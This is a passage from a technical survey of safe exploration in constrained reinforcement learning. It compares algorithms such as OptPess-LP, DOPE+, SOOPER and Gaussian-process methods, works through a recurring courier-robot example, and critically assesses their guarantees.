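The 2024 algorithm by Kitamura and colleagues with the uniform-PAC guarantee lowered the exponent from 0.93 to 6/7, or about 0.86. Stradi and colleagues then reached √K with a multiplier λ that takes only two values. It is 0 if the learner's optimistic estimate of the policy's cost is within the threshold, and (H + 1)/ζ otherwise. The larger value makes the penalty for exceeding the threshold greater than any reward gained by doing so.

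The courier example shows why this works. Dividing its rewards by 10 makes the best safe reward 7, and each extra unit of expected cost earns at most 3. With H = 10 and ζ = 1, the high value of λ is 11. A policy with excess e scores at most 7 + 3e − 11e = 7 − 8e, and a safe policy scores at most 7. No policy scores above 7, so good scores in some episodes cannot offset bad ones in others. If the total shortfall from 7 grows as √K, the sum of excesses can grow no faster.

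Because λ can jump, Stradi and colleagues use a policy learner designed for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. The algorithm also requires ζ as an input. Its bound limits the sum over training but doesn't show that the last policy is good.

Zuo and colleagues obtained both a last-policy guarantee and a much smaller sum of excesses in February 2026. Their learner plans for a threshold below d, with a margin that shrinks as k^(−1/6). Earlier algorithms used shrinking margins to cancel the total error, but this margin has to cover the error in each episode separately, so it cannot shrink faster than the error does. After an initial period, the margin covers nearly all of the error, and the sum of excesses stays almost constant as K grows.

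The slowly shrinking margin reduces reward. The sum of reward shortfalls grows as K^(5/6), which over a million episodes is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √K, ignoring constants. The proof also allows the maximum possible violation in every episode of the initial period, whose length grows at least as fast as H⁹. For H = 10 that is a billion episodes, so the bound gives no useful limit on violations during a courier's first years at work. In the experiments, the algorithm kept violations near zero from much earlier, but with the margin divided by 100,000 because the theoretical margin was too cautious.

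These results are still exceptions. Tran and colleagues note that most existing guarantees for methods of this kind cover averages, mixtures or net totals.

### What a small sum of excesses permits

A sum of excesses that grows slowly limits how often a learner can be badly unsafe. If the sum over K episodes is at most √K, then at most √K/ε episodes can exceed the threshold by ε or more, as Müller and colleagues noted in 2023. For a million episodes and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 episodes, or 1%. A limit on the net total doesn't limit this number, because episodes below the threshold can offset those above it.

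The learner may still run the all-shortcut policy, with its excess of 1, in 1,000 of those million episodes. It may also be slightly unsafe in all of them, like the courier in the last row of the table. Even a constant limit on the total excess allows every episode to be unsafe. For example, if the excess in episode k is 1/k², the total never reaches 1.65.

Planning for a slightly lower threshold makes most of the slightly unsafe episodes safe. Müller and colleagues (2024) suggest a margin of about K^((a−1)/2) when the sum of excesses over K episodes grows as Kᵃ. At most about K^((1+a)/2) episodes are then unsafe. For a million episodes and a = 0.5, the margin is about 0.03 and up to about 32,000 episodes may be unsafe. For a = 0.93, the limit is about 600,000 episodes, more than half.

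### All episodes at once

The strongest guarantee in the list is

P( V_c(π_k) ≤ d for all k ≤ K ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The joint guarantee is much stronger than a separate guarantee for each episode that its policy is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose 1,000 owners each train a courier for 1,000 episodes, with δ = 0.05. If 50 couriers are unsafe in every episode and the other 950 never are, 5% of couriers are unsafe in any given episode. If instead every courier is unsafe in 50 episodes, spread evenly over the training period, the figure is again 5%. Both outcomes are consistent with the separate guarantee. Only the first is consistent with the joint guarantee, which requires at least 95% of training runs to contain no unsafe policy.

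The joint guarantee is not better in every respect. Each outcome has 50,000 unsafe episodes, and the joint guarantee doesn't limit how unsafe the 50 failing couriers can be.

Covering all the episodes at once needs little extra caution, for the same logarithmic reason as covering many policy updates. In Liu and colleagues' 2021 analysis, the error allowed for each estimate after n visits is √(Z/n), where

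Z = log(16·S²·A·H·K/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates stay within these errors throughout training, in which case every policy that passes the learner's safety test is truly safe. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.05, going from one episode to a million makes the allowed errors only 41% larger.

The more demanding requirement is a policy known to be safe before learning starts. In 2021 Liu and colleagues proved that, with such a policy, a learner can satisfy the joint guarantee with regret that grows only as √K. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extended this to problems with very many states, provided that known features describe them linearly. Müller and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that without this kind of prior knowledge, no learner can be sure of avoiding violations,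 because it can't tell that an action is unsafe before anyone has tried it. On its first morning the courier has no data about either route, so it can't be sure that even the street is safe unless someone has told it.

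## How an algorithm stays safe while it explores

Suppose the owner has told the one-delivery courier robot that the street never leads to a collision, but nobody knows how risky the shortcut is. The robot can still try the shortcut on its first day. A collision costs 1, so the shortcut's expected cost is at most 1. If the robot takes the shortcut on 10% of its trips, its expected cost per trip is at most 0.1, whatever the true risk is.

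These trips also produce data. Let U be an upper confidence bound on the collision risk, a number that falls below the true risk with probability at most δ. The robot may then take the shortcut with probability d/U, or always if U is below d. If it has collided on 20% of n trial trips, Hoeffding's inequality gives

U = 0.2 + √(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

With δ = 0.01, U is 0.307 after 200 trials, so the robot takes the shortcut 33% of the time and earns about 5.95. After 2,000 trials, U is 0.234, and the robot takes the shortcut 43% of the time and earns about 6.56. This is closer to the best safe reward of 7, and the robot needs only a valid upper bound on the risk, not an exact estimate.

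Those figures assume that the robot calculates U once, after a number of trials fixed in advance. If the robot updates U after every trial, each update is another chance for unlucky results to make the shortcut look safer than it is. With a 1% chance of error at each of 2,000 checks, adding up the chances gives an upper bound of 20 on the probability of any error, which is no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 1.

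A slightly wider bound that holds at all checks at once solves this problem. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) prove such a bound in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. When there is a single risk to estimate, it in effect replaces log(1/δ) with log(2√(n+1)/δ). The courier would then take the shortcut 29% of the time after 200 trials and 40% after 2,000, with rewards of about 5.76 and 6.42. Being able to check after every trip lowers its reward by less than 0.2 per delivery.

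### OptPess-LP

In a larger problem, the learner must also account for where its actions lead, because a harmless action can put it in a dangerous state. The 2021 algorithm by Liu and colleagues that keeps every training policy safe is called OptPess-LP, for optimism about reward, pessimism about cost, and linear programming. It needs a baseline policy π⁰ whose expected cost c⁰ is known and below d. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following.

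1. For every step, state and action, count the visits so far, n, and average the observed rewards, costs and next states.
2. Compute a confidence radius β = √(Z/n), where Z is the logarithmic factor from the previous section.
3. Raise each cost estimate by (1 + HS)β. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself. HS covers errors in the S transition probabilities, each of which can misjudge up to H units of later cost.
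4. Raise each reward estimate by (1 + HS)(1 + 4H/(d − c⁰))β.
5. Calculate the baseline's total cost using the raised costs. If it is at least halfway from c⁰ to d, run the baseline for this episode.
6. Otherwise, solve a linear program for the policy with the highest raised reward among all those whose raised cost is at most d, and run that policy.

Step 5 is necessary because the raised costs are so large at first that even the baseline might fail the test in step 6, along with every other policy. Each run of the baseline shrinks the radii of the states and actions it visits. Once the baseline passes by a margin, policies close to it also pass, and the learner can start to deviate from it.

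This can take a long time. With a million single deliveries and δ = 0.05, the courier would take the street about 32,000 times before OptPess-LP allowed the shortcut. Even then, it could take the shortcut on only 0.6% of its trips. The simple robot could start at 10% on the first day because it used the facts that the street's cost is exactly 0 and that no trip costs more than 1. The general algorithm doesn't use these facts in its cost estimates.

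### Why no training policy exceeds the threshold

The algorithm is safe whenever all its estimates stay within their radii throughout training, which has probability at least 1 − δ. The error in a policy's estimated total cost comes from errors in the per-step costs and the transition probabilities. Step 3 adds at least as much as both together, so a policy's raised cost is never below its true cost. Every policy that passes the test in step 6 therefore has V_c(π) ≤ d, and the baseline is safe by assumption.

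Like Lu and Yi's certificates, this argument covers all policies at once, so the learner can choose its policy after looking at the data.

### Why the reward estimates need a bonus

Pessimism about cost can stop a learner from ever finding a good option, even if it knows all the rewards. Suppose the courier has used the shortcut so often that it knows the risk is 0.2. It has never tried the route through the park, which has a reward of 9 and a true risk of 0.1. Always taking the park route would be safe.

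A robot that knows nothing about the park's risk has to assume the risk is 1. Each unit of assumed cost then yields 5 units of extra reward in the park and 6/0.2 = 30 on the shortcut. The robot therefore uses its whole cost budget on the shortcut, gets a reward of 7, and never learns anything about the park. It gets 2 less than the optimal policy on every delivery, so its regret grows in proportion to K.

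A bonus for uncertainty fixes this. If the robot adds 60 units of reward per unit of uncertainty about cost, the park looks worth 65 per unit of assumed cost, and the robot tries it. As the robot collects data, the bonus and the assumed cost both shrink.

An example without the park shows how large the bonus should be. Suppose the robot's upper bound on the shortcut's risk is 0.3. The best safe policy, which takes the shortcut half the time, then appears to have a risk of 0.15, which is too high for the robot to choose it. The robot can instead follow that policy two-thirds of the time and take the street otherwise. This blend uses the shortcut on a third of trips and earns 6. With a bonus of 3 for each shortcut, it scores 7, which is what the best safe policy actually earns. The bonus equals the Lagrange multiplier, 30, times the error of 0.1 in the assumed risk.

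The general proof uses the same kind of blend. If no single reward exceeds 1, the multiplier is at most H/(d − c⁰), which explains the factor in step 4. With a bonus this large, the policy that the linear program selects always scores at least as much as the best safe policy earns. Once the learner stops using the baseline, it therefore falls short of the best safe policy by at most the amount its own policy's score exceeds what that policy earns.

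That excess shrinks with experience. The bonus falls as 1/√n, and the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is less than 2√n, so the total over K episodes grows as √K. Apart from logarithms and the time spent on the baseline, the regret is

H³√(S³AK) / (d − c⁰).

A baseline with half as much slack doubles the bound.

### Why someone has to supply the baseline

A courier robot has two routes and doesn't know which is dangerous. In one possible world the shortcut has a collision risk of 0.3 and the street has none, and in the other the risks are reversed. The robot has no data before its first trip, so its first policy is the same in both worlds. If that policy takes the shortcut with probability x, its expected cost is 0.3x in one world and 0.3(1 − x) in the other. The larger of these is at least 0.15, so under any algorithm the first policy exceeds the limit of 0.1 in at least one of the worlds.

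Papers on safe exploration therefore assume some initial knowledge. Murali and colleagues, whose safety limit applies to each state the learner visits, start with a set of states known to be safe. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025), which covers online learning with slowly changing constraints, assumes a safe starting point.

For the methods in this section, the baseline also has to be strictly safe, with a cost below d. If the courier knows that the street has a collision risk of c⁰ and that the shortcut's risk is at most U, it can take the shortcut with probability

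(d − c⁰) / (U − c⁰).

With c⁰ = 0 and U = 1, this gives the 10% from the start of the section. If the street's risk were 0.09, the robot could try the shortcut on only 1.1% of its trips. If the risk were 0.1, the robot could not try the shortcut at all.

The learner doesn't need the baseline's exact cost. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a learner that repeats the baseline until it can put a useful upper bound on the cost. For a million single deliveries and δ = 0.05, the courier would need about 8,200 trips on the street without a collision. It would then treat the street's risk as 0.033 and start to explore. This only measures how much slack the baseline has, so someone still has to know that the baseline is strictly safe.

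The paper suggests that such policies are often available and gives the example of a cautious rule-based controller for a self-driving car. That seems plausible for a car that can drive slowly, but it is less clear for tasks where the risk of every known method is close to the limit. In either case, δ doesn't include the chance that the owner is wrong about the baseline.

### When a safe policy exists but nobody knows it

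Liu and colleagues' companion algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, only needs to know that some policy has a cost of at most c⁰, for a given c⁰ < d. It guarantees that the net total of violations never exceeds a constant, but not that every episode is safe. The constant can be very large, as the example of 40 million unsafe episodes showed.

This algorithm is optimistic about cost as well as reward, so it explores freely. Its caution comes from a margin ε_k that it subtracts from the threshold in episode k. The margin shrinks roughly as √(log k / k). After choosing a policy, the algorithm updates the multiplier to

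λ ← max(0, λ + estimated cost + ε_k − d),

so the margin makes the price of cost rise faster than it otherwise would. Each new policy requires solving only an ordinary MDP, not a linear program.

The net total stays bounded because the margin is large enough. In units of H²√(S³AK log K), leaving δ out of the logarithm, the errors in the cost estimates can add up to about 8, and the margins add up to about 10. Once K is large, the margins cancel both these errors and the growth of λ, leaving only the excess from the early episodes, when the margin is too large for any policy to satisfy.

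A different approach is to look for a baseline first and explore safely afterwards. The multi-objective paper's algorithm does this when it has no safe policy to start from. One part of the learner searches for low-cost policies, while another shifts the weight towards the constraint with the least slack. The search stops when the observed slack is too large to be due to chance, and a mixture of the policies tried so far becomes the baseline.

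### Leaving the baseline sooner

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it ran the baseline for very long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, keeps the pessimistic costs and the reward bonus and adds optimism about the transition probabilities. In each episode, its linear program chooses a policy together with the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data.

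The pessimistic costs keep the favourable probabilities used in planning from making a risky policy look safe, because they include enough extra cost to cover the largest possible difference between the chosen probabilities and the true ones.

In one experiment, a device streamed media from a wireless base station and could use a fast service for at most half of its ten steps on average. The baseline used only a fifth of this allowance. Over 20 runs, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the constraint. OptPess-LP's regret was still growing linearly at the end, while DOPE's had slowed to a √K rate. An algorithm by Efroni and colleagues that doesn't have to explore safely learned fastest, but violated the constraint many times.

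Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a small flaw in DOPE's proof. The proof assumes that the extra cost for uncertainty never increases as data come in, but DOPE's formula allows it to. They fixed this with a slightly larger term. They also improved the algorithm, calling their version DOPE+. DOPE allows for an error of up to H in the remaining cost at every step. DOPE+ needs less caution because it takes into account that the remaining cost can't vary that much at every step of the same episode.

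The table gives the main term of each regret bound. The last column shows how many episodes the average regret takes to fall to 1, for S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and d − c⁰ = 1, ignoring constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

| Algorithm | Regret | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/(d − c⁰) | 4 billion |
| DOPE | H³√(S²AK)/(d − c⁰) | 400 million |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5·√(S²AK)/(d − c⁰) | 40 million |

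The lower bound for learning without a constraint is 40,000 episodes for the same problem. The remaining factor of 1,000 is the product of 100 from (H/(d − c⁰))² and 10 from the number of states. Yu and colleagues note that DOPE+ nearly matches the lower bound when the baseline's slack is a fixed share of H.

All three algorithms solve linear programs that grow with the number of states. The 2025 method by Kitamura and colleagues avoids this for problems that known features describe linearly. It repeatedly halves the range of possible weights on pessimistic cost to find the smallest one that produces a safe policy. If even a very large weight doesn't produce a policy that passes the test, the learner runs the baseline for that episode.

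To keep regret low, the learner must not run the baseline too often. Kitamura and colleagues prove that it does so only while it is still uncertain about the baseline's cost. Every run reduces that uncertainty, so the number of these episodes grows only with the logarithm of K. With k features, the main regret term is √(k⁵H⁸K)/(d − c⁰), which doesn't depend on the number of states. Computation grows polynomially, whereas an earlier method for the same kind of problem needed on the order of K^H operations and still violated the constraint.

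### Mixing each new policy with a safe one

The learner in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* doesn't have to wait on the baseline. The paper, from October 2026, deals with several rewards at once, such as speed and energy use, but its safety rule works just as well with one. Let w be an upper confidence bound on the cost of the policy that the learner would like to try. If w is above d, the learner runs the baseline with probability

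ψ = (w − d) / (w − c⁰)

and the new policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most ψc⁰ + (1 − ψ)w, which equals d.

This applies the simple courier's rule to whole policies. At the start, w is the largest cost an episode can have. For the ten-delivery courier, w = 10, so ψ = 0.9 and the robot can try a new policy with probability 0.1 on the first day.

The draw happens once, at the start of the episode, so on about one early day in ten the courier follows an untested policy all day. As far as anyone knows, that policy's expected cost could be 10. As with the coin toss in the previous section, the episode is safe only because the draw counts as part of the policy.

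After training, the learner averages the visit frequencies of all its policies to obtain a single policy. The paper's formula uses the true frequencies, but a real learner can only estimate them.

The paper's bound on lost reward contains the factor H²/(d − c⁰)², so a small slack is very expensive. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, show that the same mixing rule needs only a factor of 1/(d − c⁰) in S-OPS, a 2025 algorithm by Stradi and other colleagues for rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes. Their argument starts by rearranging the formula for ψ:

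ψ(d − c⁰) = (1 − ψ)(w − d).

The right-hand side is the probability of running the new policy times its apparent excess cost. Each time the learner runs the new policy, it collects data that reduce this apparent excess, so the sum of the right-hand side over K episodes grows only as √K. Dividing that sum by d − c⁰ gives a bound on how often the learner falls back on the baseline.

Zuo and Stradi then ask whether a learner with a poor baseline could find itself a better one. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first explores safely until it has a policy with at least half of the largest possible slack, the Slater constant ζ. It then uses that policy as its baseline. The regret is about

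√K/ζ + 1/((d − c⁰)ζ),

leaving out the dependence on the number of states, actions and steps.

Suppose the courier's only known policy has an expected cost of 0.09, and nobody has checked that always taking the street costs 0. The baseline's slack is 0.01, while ζ is 0.1. Over a million deliveries, a bound of √K/(d − c⁰) gives 100,000, while the new bound gives 10,000, plus 1,000 for the search. A weak baseline therefore slows the start, but it needn't slow learning permanently.

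They also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on this dependence on K, d − c⁰ and ζ, except by logarithmic factors. In 2025 Kitamura and colleagues had left open whether the √K term must contain a slack. This result shows that it must when rewards can change arbitrarily, but the slack is that of the safest policy, not the baseline.

### Learning without a model

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, don't estimate transition probabilities at all. Their method adjusts the parameters θ of a policy directly, as most deep-learning methods do, and maximises

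V_r(θ) + η·log(d − V_c(θ)).

The logarithm acts as a barrier because it falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches d, giving the learner a growing incentive to lower the cost. For the one-delivery courier, the maximum is at a shortcut probability of 0.5 − η/6, which loses exactly η in reward. With η = 0.3, the robot takes the shortcut 45% of the time and earns 6.7.

The learner starts from parameters known to be safe. In each round it runs a batch of trial episodes with the current policy. From these it estimates the reward, the cost and the direction in which the objective rises fastest, then takes a step in that direction. It limits the size of the step using a cautious estimate of the remaining slack, so that one step can't cross the barrier.

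The method needs a lot of data near the barrier. The slack there is roughly proportional to η, and the update divides by the slack, so a small error in the estimated slack can cause a large error in the direction. The batch size has to grow as 1/η⁴, and the number of rounds grows as about 1/η². To come within ε of the best reward, η has to be about ε, so the method needs about 1/ε⁶ samples in total.

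The constants can be far worse. With one constraint, the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)²², which is 10²² for γ = 0.9. The theorem is better read as a proof that the method eventually works than as an estimate of how long it takes.

The proof also makes several assumptions about the policies. Whenever the cost is close to d, some small change in the parameters must reduce it at a minimum rate. Otherwise, the policy can get so close to the barrier that the amount of data needed becomes impractically large. The policies must also stay random enough to keep exploring, and a common parameterisation called softmax fails this condition as its policies become deterministic. This is a problem because, with a single constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state and is deterministic in the rest. Ni and Kamgarpour suggest restricting the parameters to a bounded range, but a range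 that is too narrow may exclude the best policies, and collecting more data would not recover any reward lost as a result.

In return, the guarantee covers the last policy and every policy before it, and the learner doesn't need a simulator or a table of states. In a small grid world, the method stayed safe by choosing its own step sizes, while two other methods needed manual tuning to stay safe.

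A comparable method that keeps only the average violation at zero needs about 1/ε⁴ samples. Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the additional factor of 1/ε² to safe exploration, though they don't know whether it is unavoidable or comes from their algorithm and proof. For problems with few enough states to list, safety doesn't require so many samples. OptPess-LP is also safe in every episode, and its √K regret means that a mixture of its policies is ε-optimal after a number of episodes that grows only as 1/ε².

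## Safe exploration in continuous systems and on robots

OptPess-LP and its successors count how often the learner has tried each action in each state, which stops working when states are continuous. If the courier's state includes its exact position and speed, it practically never returns to the same state, so every count is 0 or 1 and the confidence radius √(Z/n) never shrinks. Dividing each variable into ten intervals would let the counts grow again, but a system with seven state variables would then have ten million states.

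A robot in a continuous world has to predict what will happen in states it has never visited from what it has learned in nearby ones, which works only if nearby states behave similarly. For example, a courier robot that has measured its stopping distance at 2.0 metres per second can predict the distance at 2.1, provided the distance doesn't change abruptly between those speeds.

### Gaussian processes

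A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, makes this kind of prediction precise. It starts with a kernel and a best guess at the unknown function. The kernel is a formula for how strongly the function's values at any two points are correlated. After some measurements, standard formulas give an updated guess and a standard deviation at every point, including unmeasured ones.

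For example, suppose the standard deviation is 1 everywhere before any measurement, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation between two points falls with distance along a bell curve, reaching 0.61 at a distance called the length scale. One measurement then lowers the standard deviation to 0.10 at the measured point, to 0.48 half a length scale away, and only to 0.99 two length scales away.

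A safety proof also needs the uncertainty to be calibrated. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function must lie within β standard deviations of the guess, at every point and after every episode. Vignola and colleagues use

β = B + √(2(I + 1 + log(D/δ))),

where D is the number of state variables and I is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed. B limits how far and how abruptly the true dynamics may depart from the initial guess. The owner has to supply B. If it is too small, the true dynamics may lie outside the bands, and the stated δ means nothing.

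### Sampling-Based Safe RL

Sampling-Based Safe RL, which Vignola and colleagues published in May 2026, assumes that the next state is f(s, a) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, where f is unknown. Ideally, the algorithm would test each policy against the worst function inside the bands, but finding that function is intractable, so it draws M functions from the Gaussian process before learning starts and keeps them throughout. Before each episode, it does the following.

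1. Clip each sampled function so that it stays inside all the bands so far.
2. Search for the policy with the highest expected reward under the current best guess, subject to two conditions. Its expected cost must be at most d − Δ under every one of the M functions, and its expected total uncertainty over the episode must reach a set level.
3. If there is such a policy, run it and update the Gaussian process. If there is none, stop and return the best policy that meets the cost condition alone.

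The safety proof needs only one of the M functions to be close to the truth, say within κ everywhere in each state variable. The proof doesn't require knowing which one, because the policy must pass the test on all of them. If the truth is inside the bands, clipping keeps that function close, because moving a value outside a band to the band's edge brings it nearer to the truth.

The margin Δ covers the remaining gap. Two functions that differ by κ give slightly different probabilities for the next state, by an amount of the order of κ√D/σ. Each of the H steps can then misjudge up to H·c_max of later cost, where c_max is the largest cost of a step. This gives

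Δ = κ·√D·H²·c_max / σ.

The noise is in the denominator because it blurs small differences between functions. For a robot with almost no noise, the sampled function has to be extremely close to the true one. The assumption of Gaussian noise can be relaxed if costs, rewards and policies are smooth, but the amount of data needed then grows exponentially with H.

For its guarantee of safety throughout training, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the theorem requires

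M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − p), with p = exp(−D(B²/2 + φ(κ))).

Here e^(−φ(κ)) is the chance that a random function centered on zero stays within κ of zero everywhere. If that chance is 1%, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, a system with two state variables needs about 1.6 million functions and one with seven needs about 4 × 10²⁰, but the experiments used 30 or fewer. Even 1% is optimistic, because with two state variables, 100 steps, c_max = 1 and σ = 0.1, keeping Δ at 1 requires κ to be about 0.000007.

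With this large number, the theorem covers a fixed robot whose unknown dynamics need not be drawn from the Gaussian process. Ordinary sampling guarantees ensure only that a policy will be safe in most environments drawn from some distribution.

### Exploration as a constraint

Many earlier methods add a bonus for uncertainty to the reward, and someone has to tune its weight. Here the uncertainty condition has no effect when the most rewarding safe policy already passes through uncertain states. When that policy would provide too little information, the learner must choose a more informative one.

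The learner uses the same condition to decide when to stop. Like other safe explorers, it needs a baseline policy, here one whose cost is below d by more than Δ under every function in the initial bands. The clipped functions never leave those bands, so the baseline always passes the cost test. If the search fails, it must be because every policy that passes the cost test fails the uncertainty condition, so all of these policies have low total uncertainty.

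Vignola and colleagues set the required level at εσ/(2GHβ), where G is the largest reward or cost of a single step. Below that level, the estimated reward of each of these policies is within ε/2 of its true reward. The returned policy has the highest estimate, so its true reward is at most ε below that of any other policy in the set.

The number of episodes before stopping grows at most as I³/ε². For common smooth kernels, I grows only as a power of the logarithm of the amount of data, so the dependence on ε is close to the 1/ε² rate for problems with few states. The constant in the proof contains at least H⁴.

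### Safe policies that the learner can't reach

The returned policy is within ε of the best policy that meets two requirements. The first is a cost of at most d − ξ, where ξ is slightly more than ε + Δ. The second is an unbroken path of policies, all with costs of at most d − ξ, that connects it to a policy known to be safe at the start. The best safe policy may not meet both requirements, so it can be better than this benchmark.

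Imagine a courier whose policy is a single steering angle, with a pillar straight ahead. It knows that passing well to the left is safe. Passing on the right is also safe and earns more reward, but every angle in between hits the pillar, so the safe policies form two separate regions. The courier can extend the left region almost to the edge of the pillar, because it learns from each angle it tries about angles slightly closer to the pillar. It can't reach the right region through small safe changes, so the theorem doesn't bound how much reward it gives up by staying on the left.

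The proof that an unbroken path is enough works by contradiction. If the learner stopped before certifying the whole path, the path would contain two almost identical policies, one just inside the certified set and one just outside. The uncertainty is low for the first policy, so it is nearly as low for the second, and the sampled functions can overestimate the second policy's cost by only slightly more than ε. Its true cost is at most d − ξ, so it would have passed the test too, which contradicts its being outside the certified set.

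The margin ξ can also determine whether two regions connect. If the angles between them only brushed a hedge, with an expected cost of 0.095 and d = 0.1, the regions would be connected for ξ = 0.004 and separate for ξ = 0.01.

Learners that use mixture policies don't have this problem. The courier could pass on the right with a small probability and on the left otherwise, then gradually raise that probability. The expected cost of the mixture always lies between two safe values, so the safe mixtures form a single region. Vignola and colleagues consider deterministic policies, so theirs have to change continuously. The disadvantage of mixing is that the courier sometimes follows an untested route for a whole episode.

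### Being able to get home

An older version of this idea concerns which states a learner can reach. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observed that most exploration theory assumed a learner could get from any state to any other, and so could eventually undo every mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel called a policy safe if, whenever someone recalled the robot, it could get home with at least a chosen probability.

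They gave two reasons why a list of safe states isn't enough. First, a safe policy and an unsafe one may take the same action in the same state and differ only in what they do afterwards or how often they visit that state. Second, the robot needs a single way home that works despite its uncertainty. If the way back is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a route home certainly exists, but the robot doesn't know which way to go.

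Even deciding whether such a safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforced a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Their algorithm first solves an ordinary MDP for the best way home, and then a CMDP for the best exploration policy that still lets the robot get home.

They tested it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of real Martian terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. Over 15,000 steps, an explorer with no safety constraint reduced the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 units of entropy, because it soon got stuck in a crater. The reduction was 7,680 when the required chance of return was 0.98, and 35,975 when it was 0.70. Both safety constraints made exploration more effective on this terrain, and the looser one helped more.

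In Sampling-Based Safe RL, each episode ends with a reset, which Vignola and colleagues list as a limitation. On a real robot, a reset usually means that a person carries the robot back to the start.

### Certifying states one at a time

Another line of work still requires that the robot have a way back, and also limits how dangerous each state it enters can be. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, did this with Gaussian processes, whose update time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. In September 2026, Murali and colleagues published a method that replaces them with a local weighted average, which takes the same time to update however much data the robot has.

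Both methods assume a finite grid on which the robot knows exactly where each move leads, but not how dangerous each cell is. It learns the danger from noisy measurements and a known limit on how fast danger can change with distance. For example, if ground is safe up to a steepness of 0.55 and steepness changes by at most 0.08 between adjacent cells, every neighbor of a cell with a steepness of at most 0.40 is safe. The robot may enter a cell certified as safe only if it can reach it from its current safe area and return through other certified cells.

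With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never enters an unsafe cell. This guarantee applies to every step and is much stronger than a limit on expected cost, but it suits slopes better than collisions that happen by chance. The reward guarantee compares the robot only with the best policy inside the safe area, and it can be weak. Averaging over neighbouring cells leaves an error that more data can't remove. With the settings in Murali and colleagues' experiments, ε must exceed 16, while a constant reward of 1 per step would total 100.

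In a simulation on Martian terrain, their method had no violations and the older method had one. Exploration took 0.8 seconds of computing, compared with 10.7 seconds for the older method. They also report 1,979 certified cells, compared with 674 for the older method. That comparison is hard to interpret because the terrain was a 40 by 40 grid, which has only 1,600 cells.

### Handing over to a safe policy

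*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, January 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that keeps a baseline policy ready throughout each episode. Before every action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that will follow if the robot takes that action and then switches to the baseline. If the sum is below d, the robot takes the action; otherwise, the baseline chooses.

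SOOPER obtains the pessimistic estimate by adding a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of each step, so it does not have to search for the worst function. It tries out new policies in its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the baseline would have to take over. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the baseline's remaining reward, so it learns to avoid a handover whenever it can earn more reward by continuing.

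Suppose that, for the ten-delivery courier with d = 1, the street is known to be free of collisions and the upper bound on the shortcut's risk is 0.3. The sum is 0.3 before the first collision and at least 1 afterwards. SOOPER therefore takes the shortcut until it collides, like the courier with a strict limit of one collision per episode. Its reward is 66.8, close to the best possible 70, and its expected cost is 0.89.

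With one delivery and d = 0.1, the rule keeps the courier from ever taking the shortcut, so the courier earns 4 instead of 7, however much it learns. This happens because SOOPER checks an action after the policy has drawn it, which has the same effect as judging the courier after its coin toss.

Wendl and colleagues prove that every policy used during training is safe and that regret grows roughly as √K, multiplied by a power of the information term I. Earlier methods of this type often ignored reward at first while exploring, and gave guarantees only for the final policy. The courier example doesn't contradict the theorem, because its sudden collisions violate the smoothness assumptions. But it suggests that the rule works best where a robot can reduce its risk gradually, for instance by driving a little more slowly.

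### Filtering the updates of a standard algorithm

The method that Mestres and colleagues published in November 2026 learns no model of the dynamics. It starts with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard deep-learning algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a policy's parameters to increase reward. A filter replaces each proposed change by the nearest change x that satisfies

a·(V_c(π) − d) + g·x + (b/2)·|x|² ≤ 0,

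where g is the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and a and b are positive settings. A policy with slack may use up only part of it in one update, and a policy over the threshold has to reduce its cost.

With exact values, a policy that starts safe would stay safe. In practice the learner has to estimate V_c(π) and g, and the estimates in PPO-style methods are biased, meaning that they are wrong even on average. If training starts from a safe policy, the theorem bounds the excess over d throughout K updates by

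u + e + (√J·v + e)² / (2a(b − Lh)).

Here u is the bias in the estimated cost, v is the bias in each component of g, e is the error from limited sampling, J is the number of policy parameters, h is the largest step size, and L limits how fast g can change. More episodes reduce e but not u or v. An owner who knew the whole bound could subtract it from d and restore a strict guarantee, but Mestres and colleagues say they have no tight estimates of the biases.

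The factor √J can make the bound very loose. The network that flew the drone has more than 100,000 parameters, so even if v were only 0.001, the last term would be at least 0.5 with the drone's setting of a = 0.1. The drone's cost limit corresponds to about 0.005 expected unsafe steps, after discounting, so the bound would allow about 100 times as many. With the humanoid robot's setting of a = 0.00002, the term would be 2,500 for a network of the same size and the same v, far above the largest possible discounted cost of about 100.

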